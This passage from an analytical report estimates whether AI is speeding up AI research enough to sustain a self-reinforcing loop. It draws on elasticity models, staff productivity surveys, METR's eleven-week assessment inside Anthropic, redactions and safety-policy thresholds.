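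These models all extend a trend without describing how AI would improve software, whether by generating better training data or by finding new network designs. Davidson and Houlden therefore expect to underestimate how likely extreme outcomes are. A radically new method could beat the trend, and the current approach could also stop yielding gains soon after AI takes over the research. They also assume that each doubling of effective computation will keep adding as much ability as it has in the past. Ord doubts this because much recent progress comes from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and he thinks performance may level off where no such check exists. In that case, effective computation could rise as steeply as in any of the simulations while the AI remained a poor judge of which research questions to ask.

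## What AI companies' data show about the loop today

Davidson and Houlden's simulations start on the day AI takes over all of a company's research. No company has got that far. But OpenAI and Anthropic now publish some figures on how much AI helps their researchers, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine its internal records. These figures give a rough idea of how strong the loop is now, while people still do some of the research.

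### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three links. Software efficiency affects the model's capability, capability affects research effort, and effort affects efficiency. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities. At a strength of 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the effect dies out. Above 1, each gain leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates even if the company adds no staff or chips.

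One analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. The analysis estimates from the index scores and training computation of many models that one log point of efficiency raises the index by about 6.5 points. This assumes that better software helps as much as an equal increase in training computation. The analysis puts the returns to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year.

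That leaves the effect of a better model on research. If one more index point raises research effort by a fraction x, the loop sustains itself when

1 × x × 6.5 > 1

so x has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The threshold depends on the returns to research, which are disputed. If returns are 1.89, as Epoch AI estimated by counting papers on language models, the threshold drops to 8%. If they are 0.32, the figure for OpenAI's staff alone when computing gets two-thirds of the weight, it rises to 48%.

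### Where the 9% comes from

To estimate the actual value of x, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run code. Studies from that time had not shown that AI made engineers more productive, and an influential trial by Joel Becker and colleagues found that it slowed experienced programmers down. About a year later, Anthropic staff surveyed about a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that it made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain is 1.39 log points, and dividing that by 16 gives 0.087, or about 9% per point.

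The strength of the loop is then 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, which is too weak to sustain acceleration. But while staff and chips keep growing, efficiency would eventually grow 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as it would without the loop, by the same algebra as for a growing chip supply.

The fourfold gain is the weakest number in the calculation, and Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate. It also comes from a survey about one model, while the 16 points are for another. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and they reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. That survey asked how much more *value* people created with AI, because asking about speed can mislead. For example, a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in ten minutes may have saved a day of work that nobody would otherwise have done.

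In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty judging their own productivity gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to say how large its leaders believe the speed-up is, and suggests that a third party run such surveys.

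Still, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the code each of its engineers merged per day followed a similar pattern. It was flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code, and rose faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

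If the gain per point rose in a straight line from zero at the start of the period, an average of 9% means it ended at about 17%, which is above the threshold. With a twofold gain instead of a fourfold one, it would have ended at about 9%. So whether the loop had already reached the threshold by the middle of 2026 could depend on how much Anthropic's staff exaggerate.

### Why Naam's gap is wider

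In an essay on the blog *Noahpinion*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

Much of the difference could come from the fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues use it as a generous case, to show that the loop falls short even if the staff are right, so 1.7 is closer to a minimum than a best guess for how much stronger the loop would need to be. With METR's 1.4-fold to twofold gains, it would need to be between 3.6 and 7.3 times stronger. They also note that making people more productive raises research output by less, since people are only one input. If labour has a third of the weight, roughly the share of model development costs that went on salaries in one estimate they cite,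 even the fourfold gain leaves the loop about five times too weak.

They also describe a method that doesn't need surveys. From older estimates of how far extra training can replace computation at run time, they infer that one index point makes each unit of AI labour roughly 15% to 30% more effective. The effect on research as a whole is this gain multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. If the share is 10%, the strength of the loop is 0.1 to 0.2, matching Naam's range. The strength would reach 1 only if running AI took up at least half of all research spending. These results are this report's own calculations from their formula, which assumes that companies already divide their budgets well. That is doubtful when the technology changes every few months.

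Naam himself puts more weight on how little AI systems do unaided. OpenAI has published its models' success rates on its own research tasks, grouped by how long each task would take a person. Without human help, the models succeeded on 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Their success rate was 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, and the task length at which they reached that rate was no greater in July than over the first seven months of 2026 as a whole. On METR's benchmark, Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours.

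Naam concludes that real research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest. He is probably right that it is harder, but his estimate of how much is sensitive to small changes in reliability. If 14% of even the shortest tasks need help, the success rate starts at 86%, only slightly above the 80% standard, so a small improvement in basic reliability could lengthen the horizon many times over. The comparison also counts every task where a person stepped in as a failure, although a researcher who steps in for a minute during a day-long task has still saved most of a day.

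### More chips for AI labour

No company publishes the share of its research spending that goes to running AI. The closest figure comes from OpenAI. When it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said the share of its research computing used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

That share must have started at 1% or less, since a share can't exceed 100%. In the equation E = cA, the increase raises c, the computing power for AI researchers, and leaves A, software efficiency, unchanged. OpenAI gave its AI systems a larger part of its chips, which required no improvement in software and can't be repeated on the same scale. A 100-fold increase through efficiency would not have taken chips from other uses.

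The figure is better evidence of how much OpenAI values AI labour. Chips running coding agents can't run experiments at the same time, and experiments took about 90% of the company's research computing in 2024. OpenAI presumably expected to gain more from the agents than it lost in experiments.

The reallocation also lowers the estimated returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues left it out because they don't know the spending shares. If running AI averaged 5% of research spending over those six months, its growth alone would have added at least 0.46 log points a year to research effort. Assuming efficiency kept growing threefold a year, the estimate would then fall from 1 to 0.73, and the threshold would rise from 15% to 21%. This correction would be too large if efficiency also sped up, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did.

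### When Claude "leads"

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on over 90% of the work that month. Naam points out that Anthropic's chart shows no tasks that AI completed entirely on its own.

That is a fast rise for six months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work, including choosing what to research, is no harder to hand over than the work Claude leads now.

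Anthropic's 26% can't be compared with the 83% of research effort that AI has to supply at returns of 1.2, because the 26% is a share of tasks, and people still supervise Claude on them. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who led the work. Those models may give Claude too much credit, especially when they have only a written record and can't see what the researcher decided beforehand.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

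The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw records of training computation, staff numbers, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents.

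METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

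The result depends on METR's method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treated the benchmarks, and only 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

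The estimate also depends on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, an earlier estimate without the newest of Anthropic's internal models was about 1.7, and someone looking only at public models could explain the data as a single jump when Mythos arrived. The strongest evidence for a lasting change of pace therefore comes from models outsiders can't test.

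METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. If so, software has to account for all of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite annual growth of four- to fivefold in training computation and threefold in efficiency. If the index follows the product of the two and computation kept growing at its old pace, efficiency would have to grow about 40-fold a year for the index to rise twice as fast. That is far above the published estimates for language models. Either Anthropic's software has improved at an extraordinary rate, or the index has risen for another reason, such as more training on the kinds of task it tests.

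The index measures well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities like these, which may be enough to improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. A company's progress on narrow abilities could speed up greatly while its models' judgement on open-ended problems improved no faster than before.

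### What made Anthropic faster

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Rodriguez explains part of the reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Rapid hiring, new data or a big research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR thinks they can't explain why it has lasted. METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, so the 80% estimate applies to October 2026, not the whole year.

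If AI caused 80% of a doubling in pace, progress without it would have run at 1.2 times the old rate instead of twice the old rate, so AI sped it up by a factor of about 1.7. Staff report a far larger effect. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Even if all the researchers did work 12 times as fast, the company would still have to wait for experiments and training runs, so overall progress would speed up by less. But the gap between 12 and 1.7 is wide enough to suggest that staff also overrate their gains.

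The doubling in reported productivity would meet the earlier test's 15% threshold only if the internal model scored less than about 4.5 index points above Mythos 5. The model's score is not public.

METR found that people still direct the work and AI mostly assists them, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

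### A doubling that might not last

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is too weak to sustain faster progress on its own, which is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace. A loop with a strength of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of software progress as long as staff and chips keep growing, and the pace falls back once they stop. Anthropic's computing power was still growing throughout the period. If AI's 1.7-fold contribution were already the full effect, it would imply a strength of 0.4. If the pace is still climbing, the strength is greater, and one year of data can't show which is the case.

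Cunningham and colleagues also describe a "growth spurt", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits overall progress. If a training run spends half its computation on each of two processes and AI can improve only one of them, eliminating that process's computation would only double the run's efficiency. Other improvements have low limits. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its use of the chip. AI is likely to help first where results are quick to check, as with code that makes models run faster, and these areas may have the least room for improvement.

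The two pieces of work are not fully independent, because Tom Cunningham and one of his co-authors work at METR, which also financially supported their paper.

### Funding and redactions

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. It accepts free access and tokens from AI companies, which it uses for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. It therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with companies like Anthropic. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like rapid progress. In August, however, the company had claimed a smaller speed-up than the one METR found.

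The redactions are a bigger problem. The terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and let METR disclose that it had done so and say whether the conclusions relied on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material "could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

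Outsiders can examine the 1.9 figure to some extent, because its method is described and METR published how much it changes under different choices. They have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger precautions once AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. In August 2026 the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version of the report, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2 and it called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from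 Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's threshold.

In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still claimed only a speed-up of at least 1.5. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says the company based this decision on the models it expects to build and the overall pace of its research, not on how its existing models perform. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

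Saying that the pace of progress has doubled for all reasons together is a weaker claim than saying that AI alone has doubled it. On METR's central figures, total progress is twice as fast, while AI's own contribution is a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic could therefore have passed the doubling threshold on the first reading but not the second, on the same data. Neither figure shows whether the pace would keep rising on fixed hardware, which depends on the returns to research.

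### The missing measurements

The table sets out the main gaps, largely from the list that Cunningham and colleagues compiled.

| Part of the loop | What outsiders have now | What would measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns to research | Total staff numbers, and training computation up to about 2024 | Training computation of newer models, and research spending on staff, experiments and running AI, year by year |
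| Effect of a better model on research | Staff surveys and lines of code | A randomised trial that gives some teams an older model |
| Effect of efficiency on capability | A fitted line between index scores and training computation | Efficiency measured at several sizes of training run |
| How well labour replaces experiments | Inconclusive estimates from company budgets | Managers' estimates of progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both |
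| AI's unaided contribution | OpenAI's success rates by task length and Anthropic's ratings of who leads | The share of technical advances that AI produces, and its results on real training problems |

A company could fill the largest gap in the evidence with a trial that assigns models to research teams at random for a few months, then compares the efficiency gains each group finds. Models one index point apart would be too similar, since noise could easily hide a 15% difference between research teams. With models five points apart, the threshold is a gain of about 2.2 times, which a trial of moderate size might detect. The trial would avoid the problems with self-reports because it would measure completed research. Teams with the older model would have to work separately from the others, or they would benefit from their colleagues' discoveries.

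Companies already hold much of the remaining data. METR saw Anthropic's records of algorithmic efficiency, training computation, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, which together cover most of what is needed to estimate returns to research. McCandlish objects that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a road map. That is a strong reason to withhold methods but a weaker one to withhold growth rates. If a company reported that efficiency rose fivefold in a year while research spending tripled, outsiders could calculate the returns themselves, and competitors would learn little about how to do the same.
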